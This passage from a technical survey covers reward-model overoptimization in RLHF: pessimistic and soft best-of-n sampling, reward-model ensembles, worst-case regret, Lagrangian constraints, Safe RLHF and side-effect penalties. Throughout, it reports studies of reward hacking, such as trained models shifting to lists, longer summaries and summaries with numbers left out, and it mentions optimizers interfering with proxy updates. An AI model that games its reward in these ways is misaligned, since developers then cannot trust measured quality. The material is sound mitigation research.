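| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic sampler had the higher average in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also gave the pessimistic sampler an advantage, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ for each case but did not tune $n$. With the weakest reward model, its main benefit was avoiding most of the harm that best-of-n did on GSM8K and MMLU.

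Huang and colleagues suspect that its advantage didn't show because of the tasks they used. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy samples the base policy's correct answers in their original proportions. The ratio of its probability to the base policy's is therefore the same for every correct answer, so $C_\infty=C$, and the theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n will be nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference on tasks such as judging whole proofs, which they did not test.

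### Tuning soft selection

*Soft best-of-n* also separates computation from optimization pressure. It draws $n$ answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat r}$. At $\lambda=0$ it returns a random draw, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed $\lambda$, drawing more samples brings it closer to the exponentially reweighted policy $\pi_\lambda$, so extra samples alone can't push it beyond that policy.

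Khalaf and colleagues add *best-of-Poisson*, which runs best-of-n with a random number of samples: one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean, $\mu$, is the method's only parameter. If the proxy scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, its KL divergence exceeds that of the exponentially reweighted policy with the same proxy value by at most 0.007 nats. It makes no output more than $\mu+1$ times as likely as under the base policy, so the cost bound applies to it too.

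*HedgeTune*, their tuning procedure from the first section, sets the dial for any of these methods by finding where true value stops rising. For best-of-n, let $u$ be an answer's percentile in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1. The selected answer's percentile has density $n\,u^{n-1}$, and differentiating the expected true reward with respect to $n$ gives

$$\frac{dV}{dn}=\mathrm{Cov}_n(r,\log u),$$

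where the covariance is over the answers that best-of-n selects. This is the covariance rule again, with the logarithm of the rank in place of the proxy score. In soft best-of-n, developers fix $n$ and tune $\lambda$. With few samples, even the highest $\lambda$ may not reach the peak, and HedgeTune then returns the best value available.

Like any use of the covariance rule, this requires true rewards, or an independent and more trustworthy signal, for a set of sample answers. A zero derivative could also mark a trough or a lower peak, since some curves turn more than once.

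### Caution learned from prediction error

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) change the scores instead of the selection rule. They argue that the chi-squared method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method, *caution*, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is and subtracts a penalty from its score.

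The estimate comes from a small network trained to predict features from one layer of the reward model. It trains on ordinary answers from the base policy, which need no labels. The network predicts well on similar answers and tends to fail on unusual ones, so its squared prediction error $\alpha(y)$ serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Best-of-n then selects the answer with the highest $\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\alpha(y)$. This subtracts the prediction error as a penalty, whereas reinforcement learning already uses the same kind of error as a bonus to reward agents for exploring.

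Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K questions, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base policy and OASST as the reward model. They tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
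|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy depended on the source of the features. At the best penalty strength, it was 81.0% at 512 samples, compared with 74.9% when the network learned to predict a random network's features instead. Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear model with strong assumptions, caution's advantage over best-of-n grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

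On the other two benchmarks, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. The reward model was apparently so poor there that giving it any weight did harm, so these results are better evidence for staying near typical behavior than for correcting a useful proxy. The main results compare caution with ordinary best-of-n, so they don't show whether caution is less conservative than the chi-squared sampler in practice. The penalty would also apply to an excellent but unusual answer, because prediction error measures unfamiliarity, not whether the reward model's high score is wrong.

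## Penalizing uncertainty in the reward estimate

Developers can estimate how uncertain each output's score is and lower the score more when the uncertainty is greater, instead of penalizing unfamiliar answers. The optimizer then gains less from outputs with uncertain scores.

### The cautious effective reward

Suppose that developers have a probability distribution $p$ over each output's true reward, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should then replace the score in the KL-penalized objective. Their cautious answer imagines an adversary who can swap $p$ for a less favorable distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence between them:

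$$\tilde r=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}.$$

This is the KL-penalized problem from the first section with the sign of the reward reversed. By the same steps, the solution is $p$ reweighted toward low rewards, $Q^*\propto p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, and the minimum is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

If $p$ is normal, the expectation is $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and

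$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

For example, output $A$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while output $B$ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The base policy produces both outputs equally often, and the policy's KL penalty also has strength $\beta=0.5$.

| Reward used | $A$ | $B$ | Probability of $A$ after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 60% |
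| Cautious | 0.00 | 0.76 | 18% |
| Optimistic | 2.00 | 0.84 | 91% |

The cautious reward ranks $B$ first whenever $\beta$ is below 2.4. The uncertainty penalty grows as the KL penalty weakens, so the optimizer can move further from the reference policy but receives less reward for outputs whose reward estimates are uncertain.

The optimistic row comes from a different derivation in the same paper. It treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an output is optimal and averages this probability over the uncertainty in the reward. The result is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, or $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a normal distribution. Ordinary KL-penalized optimization favors groups of outputs with variable scores in the same way, which is why wrong answers became dominant under strong optimization in an earlier example.

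If $p$ is right, neither correction maximizes expected true value, which depends only on each output's mean reward. The best policy for a given KL divergence therefore uses $\mu$ unchanged. The cautious penalty can raise true value on average only if $\mu$ is too high for uncertain outputs, which is likely when $\mu$ is just a fitted score. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and the scores of $A$ and $B$ are measurements with the stated standard deviations. The expected true rewards are then 0.5 and 0.77, so $B$ is the better choice. But replacing scores with expected true rewards pulls them toward the average and would raise a score of $-1$, whereas the cautious penalty lowers every uncertain score.

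### Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble

An ordinary reward model gives a single score, with no estimate of its uncertainty. Developers usually get an estimate by training an *ensemble* of reward models with different random seeds and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to combine the members' scores: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus $\lambda$ times their variance. The mean is not cautious, because one member that greatly overrates an output can pull it up. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the output.

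Hahami and colleagues show that the cautious reward approaches the mean as $\beta\to\infty$ and the minimum as $\beta\to0$, and that it equals the variance-penalized reward with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ when the reward is normally distributed. They ran no experiments, but they propose using this formula to set $\lambda$ from the policy's KL coefficient, which would leave nothing extra to tune. However, they equate the policy's coefficient with the adversary's only for simplicity, and they acknowledge that the two can differ.

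Variance estimates from small ensembles are also inaccurate. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the variance. The variance formula can give an output a lower reward than any member does. If eight of ten members score an output at 1 and two score it at $-1$, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives $-2.6$, while the exact cautious reward is $-0.84$.

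Preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each ensemble member can add its own constant to all of a prompt's scores. Taking the minimum across members may then simply select the one with the lowest constant. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solve this by training each member to keep the sum of the two scores in every comparison close to zero.

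### Gains with a simulated true reward

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. Their main ensembles had five 44-million-parameter reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different seeds. In some tests they flipped 25% of the labels, since human annotators disagree at about that rate.

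In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all reached a higher final gold score than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean overoptimized when labels were noisy, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of gold score. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization and ended with a much lower gold score. Disagreement between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This is good evidence that a policy moves toward outputs on which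 the members disagree unless discouraged.

The gains persisted with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, and ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well. But the gold model produced the labels and the only errors added were random flips, so the data contained no systematic mistakes for every member to learn.

### Errors that every member shares

If each member's error has variance $v$ and any two members' errors have correlation $c$, the variance of the mean's error is

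$$v\left(c+\frac{1-c}{K}\right)$$

for $K$ members. With five members and a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 16% of the error variance, and no number of members can remove more than 20%. The other two rules have the same blind spot. If every member overrates long summaries by one point, the minimum is one point too high and the variance is zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much of their error the members of a reward-model ensemble share. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 models of the largest size were about equally accurate (71.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). Their scores differed much more on the outputs that optimization selects. The best of 64 summaries had an average score of 2.88 from the model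 used to select it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Rescoring with models that shared the selecting model's pretraining therefore revealed only about half of the overrating that models with different pretraining revealed. A plausible explanation is that models with different fine-tuning seeds still start from the same pretrained features.

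Ensembles with varied pretraining accordingly did best. When best-of-64 sampling chose summaries by the mean score of five of the largest reward models, they beat the base policy's summaries 90.0% of the time with varied pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining. A single reward model achieved 85.3%. Using the lowest of the five scores was generally no better than using the mean, and here it achieved 88.3% with varied pretraining. These comparisons were scored with a larger reward model trained on the same data, which probably shared some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data showed more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs.

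Some reward hacking persisted with every ensemble. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Ensemble members disagree about borderline cases near the training data, but farther away they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement can be mistaken for certainty.

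Ensembles that require less compute risk sharing even more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their final layer. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compared ensembles with Bayesian methods, found that a reward model's size and starting point affected its accuracy and calibration most. It recommends starting from models already tuned for reward modeling. This may improve each member, but starting them all from the same tuned model could make their errors more alike, and the study did not test the reward models under optimization.

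### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Developers can also skip the probabilities and protect against every reward in some set. Earlier sections did this for rewards within a given angle of the proxy or with a given correlation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, considers every reward whose errors on a prompt's possible responses add up to at most $\delta$ in absolute size. The policy with the best worst-case value then maximizes

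$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,$$

because the most damaging error falls entirely on the policy's most likely response. The penalty is the same whether that response has the highest proxy score or the lowest.

Wang and colleagues propose minimizing worst-case *regret* instead:

$$\min_\pi\max_s\left\{\max_i s_i-\sum_j\pi_js_j\right\},$$

where $s$ ranges over the same possible rewards. If all rewards are bad, no policy could have done well, so this objective doesn't hold the bad outcome against the policy. Raising response $i$ by $\delta$ improves the best alternative by $\delta$ and the policy by only $\delta\pi_i$. The worst-case regret is therefore

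$$\max_i\left\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\right\}-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

It is largest when a response has a high score but the policy rarely gives it. Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. The table gives each response's probability under each objective.

| Error budget $\delta$ | Maximize the proxy | Best worst-case value | Least worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 0% |
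| 3 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 47%, 40%, 13% |

If the proxy is exactly right and $\delta=3$, maximizing worst-case value yields a true value of 0.60, minimizing worst-case regret yields 0.79, and maximizing the proxy yields 1. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret does at least as well as maximizing worst-case value whenever the proxy ranks responses correctly, but in that case no restriction helps. If the true ranking were the reverse of the proxy's, the same proof would show that maximizing worst-case value does at least as well as minimizing worst-case regret. The theorem therefore shows that minimizing worst-case regret loses less true value when caution is unnecessary. It doesn't show that the method protects better when the proxy is wrong.

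As $\delta$ grows, both objectives push the policy toward giving every response equal probability, which for a language model would mean mostly random text. The training algorithm avoids this by working with 16 answers sampled from the current policy. It adds a bonus of $\delta w_i$ to answer $i$'s score, where the weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and are proportional to $e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$, and $\tau$ controls how widely the bonus spreads. (In practice, the algorithm rescales $\delta$ and the probabilities to the sampled group.) The bonus goes mainly to high-scoring answers that the policy gives too rarely, so it hedges between good candidates instead of lowering the scores of doubtful ones. The budget $\delta$ grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, on the assumption that the proxy becomes less reliable farther away.

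Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a proxy that agreed with a held-out gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table gives the highest gold score each method reached, relative to the initial policy and averaged over five seeds. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each answer against others for the same prompt.

| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Regret, bonus spread over answers | 1.43 |
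| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, bonus to one answer | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Optimizing worst-case value did worse than ordinary training, which supports the criticism that it is too cautious. The case for regret is weaker, because only the version with the spread-out bonus beat GRPO, and the researchers tuned its settings with the gold model. The ensemble results are hard to interpret because the ensemble used five small models of different kinds from the proxy used by the other methods. The methods performed much more similarly with a proxy that agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time.

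### Limiting the policy or repairing the proxy

Wang and colleagues argue that a KL limit reduces the damage a bad proxy can do but "does not repair the proxy itself". This is right in the sense that, under a KL penalty of any strength, outputs with higher proxy scores have their probabilities multiplied by larger factors. If the proxy ranks a bad output above a good one, the bad output therefore always gets the larger factor. The cautious reward can reverse this order, as it did for $A$ and $B$.

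But a KL limit can do more than reduce damage. In the five-output example under proxy A, the best KL penalty raised true value to more than double the base policy's, even though the proxy's ranking was still wrong. Wang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero for every method, so their experiments can't settle the question.

Eisenstein and colleagues varied both the reward and the penalty. The table shows the average score the larger reward model assigned in the dialogue task, after training against 220-million-parameter reward models. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

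| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, varied pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Under the strongest penalty shown, the choice of proxy hardly mattered. When the penalty was weak enough for the policy to use the better proxy, that proxy raised the highest score from 1.43 to 1.75. Even the best ensemble lost value when the penalty became weaker still, so a KL penalty was still needed to stay near the highest score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use one.

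*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for doing without a KL penalty. They fine-tune the reward model to give low scores, relative to a reference policy's answers, to the answers best-of-n would select with it, while still predicting people's choices. Lowering a high score that the preference data support makes those predictions worse, so the fine-tuning mainly lowers scores that the data don't support. In tests on summarizing Reddit posts, this raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. With this reward model and no KL penalty, PPO produced a policy that was far from the data but generally matched or beat DPO and chi-squared preference optimization.

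This method still restricts the optimizer somewhat, because the reward model trains only against best-of-n with a fixed number of samples from the base policy. The theoretical guarantee also compares the result only with best-of-n policies that the preference data cover. PPO can move beyond the answers that the reward model learned to mark down, so the guarantee doesn't explain why PPO succeeded without a penalty in the experiments.

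## Constraints on separate measures and on side effects

The methods described so far combine everything developers want into a single proxy and then limit the policy or adjust the scores. Developers can instead keep several measures separate, maximize one and set limits on the others. A driving agent, for example, might minimize travel time while keeping hard braking below a set rate. The policy can then move far from the base policy, as long as the other measures stay within their limits.

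### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds costs and thresholds to an ordinary Markov decision process. If $C_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $i$ under a policy and $\tau_i$ is its threshold, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \hat V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi)\le\tau_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

To keep a quantity high instead of low, developers reverse its sign. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, and each constraint cuts it along a plane and removes one side. The best remaining point may lie on the cut instead of at an original corner, so the best policy may have to randomize. For example, if one policy has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, another has 0 for both, and the cost limit is 0.5, the best choice is to follow each policy half of the time.

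### The Lagrangian method

The usual algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable price $\nu$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. It looks for a policy and a price that balance in

$$\hat V(\pi)-\nu\,\bigl(C(\pi)-\tau\bigr).$$

1. Train the policy for a while on the reward minus $\nu$ times the cost.
2. Estimate the new policy's average cost.
3. Raise $\nu$ in proportion to the excess if the cost is above the threshold. Lower it, but never below zero, if the cost is under the threshold.
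4. Repeat until the policy and the price settle.

*PPO-Lagrangian*, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes, uses PPO for the first step.

In the two-policy example, no fixed multiplier $\nu$ reliably produces the half-and-half mixture. The first policy scores higher when $\nu$ is below 1, the second scores higher when it is above 1, and they tie at 1. If the multiplier is adjusted during training, the optimizer may keep switching between the two policies, so that only the average over training meets the constraint.

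A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ removes this difficulty because it makes the best policy unique for each multiplier $\nu$. That policy is the base policy reweighted by $e^{(\hat r-\nu c)/\beta}$. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show that the derivative of its average cost with respect to $\nu$ is $-\mathrm{Var}(c)/\beta$, where the variance is taken within each prompt. The average cost therefore never rises as $\nu$ increases, and a simple search finds the right multiplier. They estimate this multiplier from a small set of prompts, then use $\hat r-\nu c$ to rank best-of-n samples without training the policy.

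The same calculation gives the effect on true value:

$$\frac{dV}{d\nu}=-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,c).$$

Tightening a constraint raises true value when outputs that count more against the constraint tend to have low true reward under the current policy, and lowers it when they tend to have high true reward.

For example, suppose the base policy is equally likely to refuse a request, answer it carefully or answer it recklessly. The reward model scores these outputs 0, 1 and 2, the cost model gives them $-1$, $-1$ and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and $-1$. With $\beta=0.5$, the results are as follows.

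| Price $\nu$ | Average cost | Proxy reward | Reckless answers | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.85 | 87% | −0.75 |
| 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 0.68 | −0.70 | 0.99 | 10% | 0.69 |
| 1 | −0.95 | 0.90 | 2% | 0.85 |

If the threshold is 0 and each update adds a tenth of the excess cost to the Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.16, 0.27 and 0.34, and settles at 0.43. The average cost then equals the threshold, but a third of the answers are reckless, because the safe answers offset them.

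### Proxy points

Constraints can also keep an optimizer from pursuing the proxy itself too far. Developers often add the scores of several reward models together, and each score may stop being a good guide to quality at a different value. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) defines a reward model's *proxy point* as the score above which further increases lower evaluated quality.

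They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person wrote. The other measured whether the new line had the same intent as the person's line, such as asking a question. The stand-in for true reward averaged three measures of overlap with the human text and three measures of diversity.

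Training on either component alone first raised the evaluation score and then lowered it. A surface fitted to the evaluation scores as a function of both components peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the peaks found for each component separately. The components are correlated, so optimizing one also changes the other, and the best level of each depends on the other.

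The researchers used these two scores as thresholds in several ways. The most successful version minimized KL divergence from the base policy while holding each component exactly at its proxy point. If a component went too high, its multiplier could become negative, and training then pushed the component down. A version that required each component only to reach its proxy point or exceed it did almost as well. Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights and a KL penalty. Maximizing the weighted sum with a cap on each component did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable optimization.

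Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and so did using the points found for each component separately. When training ran three times as long, the version with exact targets was more stable than PPO.

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs with repeated access to the evaluation score. Moskovitz and colleagues also used ten runs to choose PPO's weights, so the comparison was fair in this respect. They then developed a method that uses less compute by searching for thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length. It trains the policy until it reaches a pair of thresholds, evaluates it, and uses the result to choose the next pair. This performed well, but the range of achievable pairs was small, so even the initial guesses had a fair chance of being reasonable.

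The researchers chose the evaluation score because it rises and then falls as either component increases, not to model human preferences. The experiment is good evidence that constraints can prevent overoptimization once developers have located it, at least with one small model and two components. It doesn't show how often overoptimization occurs. A proxy point may also depend on the training method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with and without a KL penalty reached the same gold score at different proxy scores.

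### Safety as a constraint

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to the conflict between helpful and harmless answers. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled each answer safe or unsafe. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

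The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It gives unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative ones, so a cost of zero marks the crowdworkers' boundary between safe and unsafe.

The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead. They set the threshold at 0 in the first round of training and at $-3$ in the next two, which left some margin for the offsetting in the example above. Between rounds, they collected new comparisons and added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

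After three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These human judgments are better evidence about true value than the cost model's own scores would be. The new data and prompts also contributed, so the constraint doesn't account for the whole improvement.

A comparison with fixed weights isolates the constraint's effect better. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. When GPT-4 judged the results, even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In the idealized KL-penalized problem, the right fixed weight gives the same policy as the constraint, so the multiplier's advantage must come from the training process or from their not having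 tried the right weight.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and proposes a constraint that holds with high probability. The constraint still applies to cost as predicted by a learned model. In the last two rounds of Safe RLHF, the learned cost model misclassified about one test answer in seven.

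### A constraint satisfied on learned scores

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, train on a fixed set of comparisons without collecting new answers. Their experiment maximized safety subject to a constraint on helpfulness. They fitted one reward to the safety preferences and another to the helpfulness preferences in about 74,000 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy only had to choose between the two answers already in the dataset.

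The threshold was an estimated helpfulness of $-0.6473$, 70% of the way from the reference policy's average to the highest available average. The reference policy scored $-0.8867$, a shortfall of 0.2394. The learned policy scored $-0.6479$, a shortfall of 0.0006, and had no shortfall on the test data. Its estimated safety also improved, from $-1.90$ to $-1.60$.

These numbers show that the algorithm solved the problem it was given. They provide little evidence about true value, because the helpfulness model that set the threshold also measured success, and no person judged the result. Latham and Moharrami say that the scores don't measure true welfare. With only two existing answers per prompt, optimizing the policy also had little chance of exposing new errors in the reward models.

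Their theory explains what would be needed to draw a conclusion about true helpfulness. If the learned helpfulness reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on any answer, then with high probability the true shortfall after $T$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{\text{constant}}{T+1}.$$

More computation removes the second term but not the first. Developers can guarantee that the true constraint holds by raising the threshold by $\varepsilon$, provided some policy can still meet the raised threshold. This margin can be impractically large. In the experiment, the fitted reward parameters had a size of about 116, which gives an error bound of about 232 in the main theorem, while the algorithm removed a shortfall of only 0.24.

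### When the objective leaves something out

A constraint protects only what it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens to everything left unmeasured. In its model, true value increases with each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only some of those attributes. Limited resources force the optimizer to trade attributes against each other.

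Suppose a factory owner cares about output $x$ and the condition of the machines $y$. Together they can use at most 6 units of resources, so $x+y\le6$. Each additional unit of either is worth half as much as the one before:

$$V=2-2^{-x}-2^{-y}.$$

An optimizer that is rewarded only for output keeps moving resources away from maintenance.

| Output $x$ | Machine condition $y$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
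| 1 | 5 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 8 | −2 | −2.00 |
| 16 | −10 | −1,022 |

True value rises at first because output is scarce. It falls once the machines become the scarcer of the two, and it falls without limit if their condition can deteriorate forever. If their condition can't fall below 0, optimization ends at 0.98, which is worse than the starting point but not catastrophic. If true value were $x+y$, moving resources between the two would do no harm.

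Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value is guaranteed to decline when, for every level of true value, the feasible states with at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that any state far enough away in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute brings true value below any chosen level.

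The proof considers the set of all feasible states with true value of at least $u$. This set is closed and bounded, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. Shifting a little from an attribute the proxy omits to one it includes raises the score further. The new state must have true value below $u$, because no state in the set scores that high. An optimizer that reaches the highest possible proxy scores must therefore leave the set. The condition is also necessary, because without it there is a proxy and a path along which true value keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

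### Two remedies for omitted attributes

The first remedy is to forbid any change in attributes the proxy leaves out. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly while the omitted ones stay fixed, every proxy gain is an equal gain in true value. But this restriction can also prevent useful changes. Starting from the first row of the table, the optimizer could not change anything, because more output would require less maintenance. Starting instead from $x=1$ and $y=3$, it could use the two spare units to raise true value from 1.38 to 1.75.

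The other remedy is to update the proxy frequently. At each step, people choose the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the factory, they would reward output until $x=y=3$ and then switch the optimizer off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value rises at each step if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates. If it can waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. People must also know which attributes matter most, and the optimizer must not interfere with the updates.

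Neither remedy is guaranteed to reach the best state, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining them does, under further assumptions about the shapes of the value and resource functions. In each round, the proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource, and all others stay fixed. The optimizer then moves resources to where they are worth more, and the rounds repeat until no such move is left.

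### Attainable utility preservation

Holding every omitted attribute fixed requires a list of those attributes. *Attainable utility preservation* avoids the need for a list by limiting changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, motivates this method with the example of a factory robot whose designers can correct its reward after seeing a mistake. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. An agent that remains able to pursue many goals may remain able to pursue the correct one.

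Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

$$\hat r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, and it is small for actions that are easy to undo. At the discount factor of 0.97 used in the experiments, if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within five steps, their attainable values differ by at most 14% of the largest possible amount.

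The researchers tested the method in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die on a grid. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. The reward ignores green patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them. The method had one auxiliary goal, which a small network generated from random exploration without any information about green cells. The table compares the method with ordinary PPO.

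| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The penalty therefore reduced side effects in every task and lowered the task reward in only one. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, but they don't know why. They tested agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase with the number of those environments.

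A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state often prevented more side effects when the environment was otherwise static, but it reduced task reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. Comparing each action with doing nothing avoids penalizing the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

The strength of the penalty still matters. With a final $\lambda$ of 0.1, the agent did well. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using more auxiliary goals also worked poorly, contrary to earlier results in small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. They caution that the method may miss effects far from the agent if these don't change its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals.

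### Whether constraints only move the problem

Each constraint needs a measure and a threshold, so constraints may only move the specification problem elsewhere. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that listing every constraint, like specifying a reward, is difficult. General penalties don't fully avoid this difficulty, and *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that a measure of side effects that works in many settings is hard to define.

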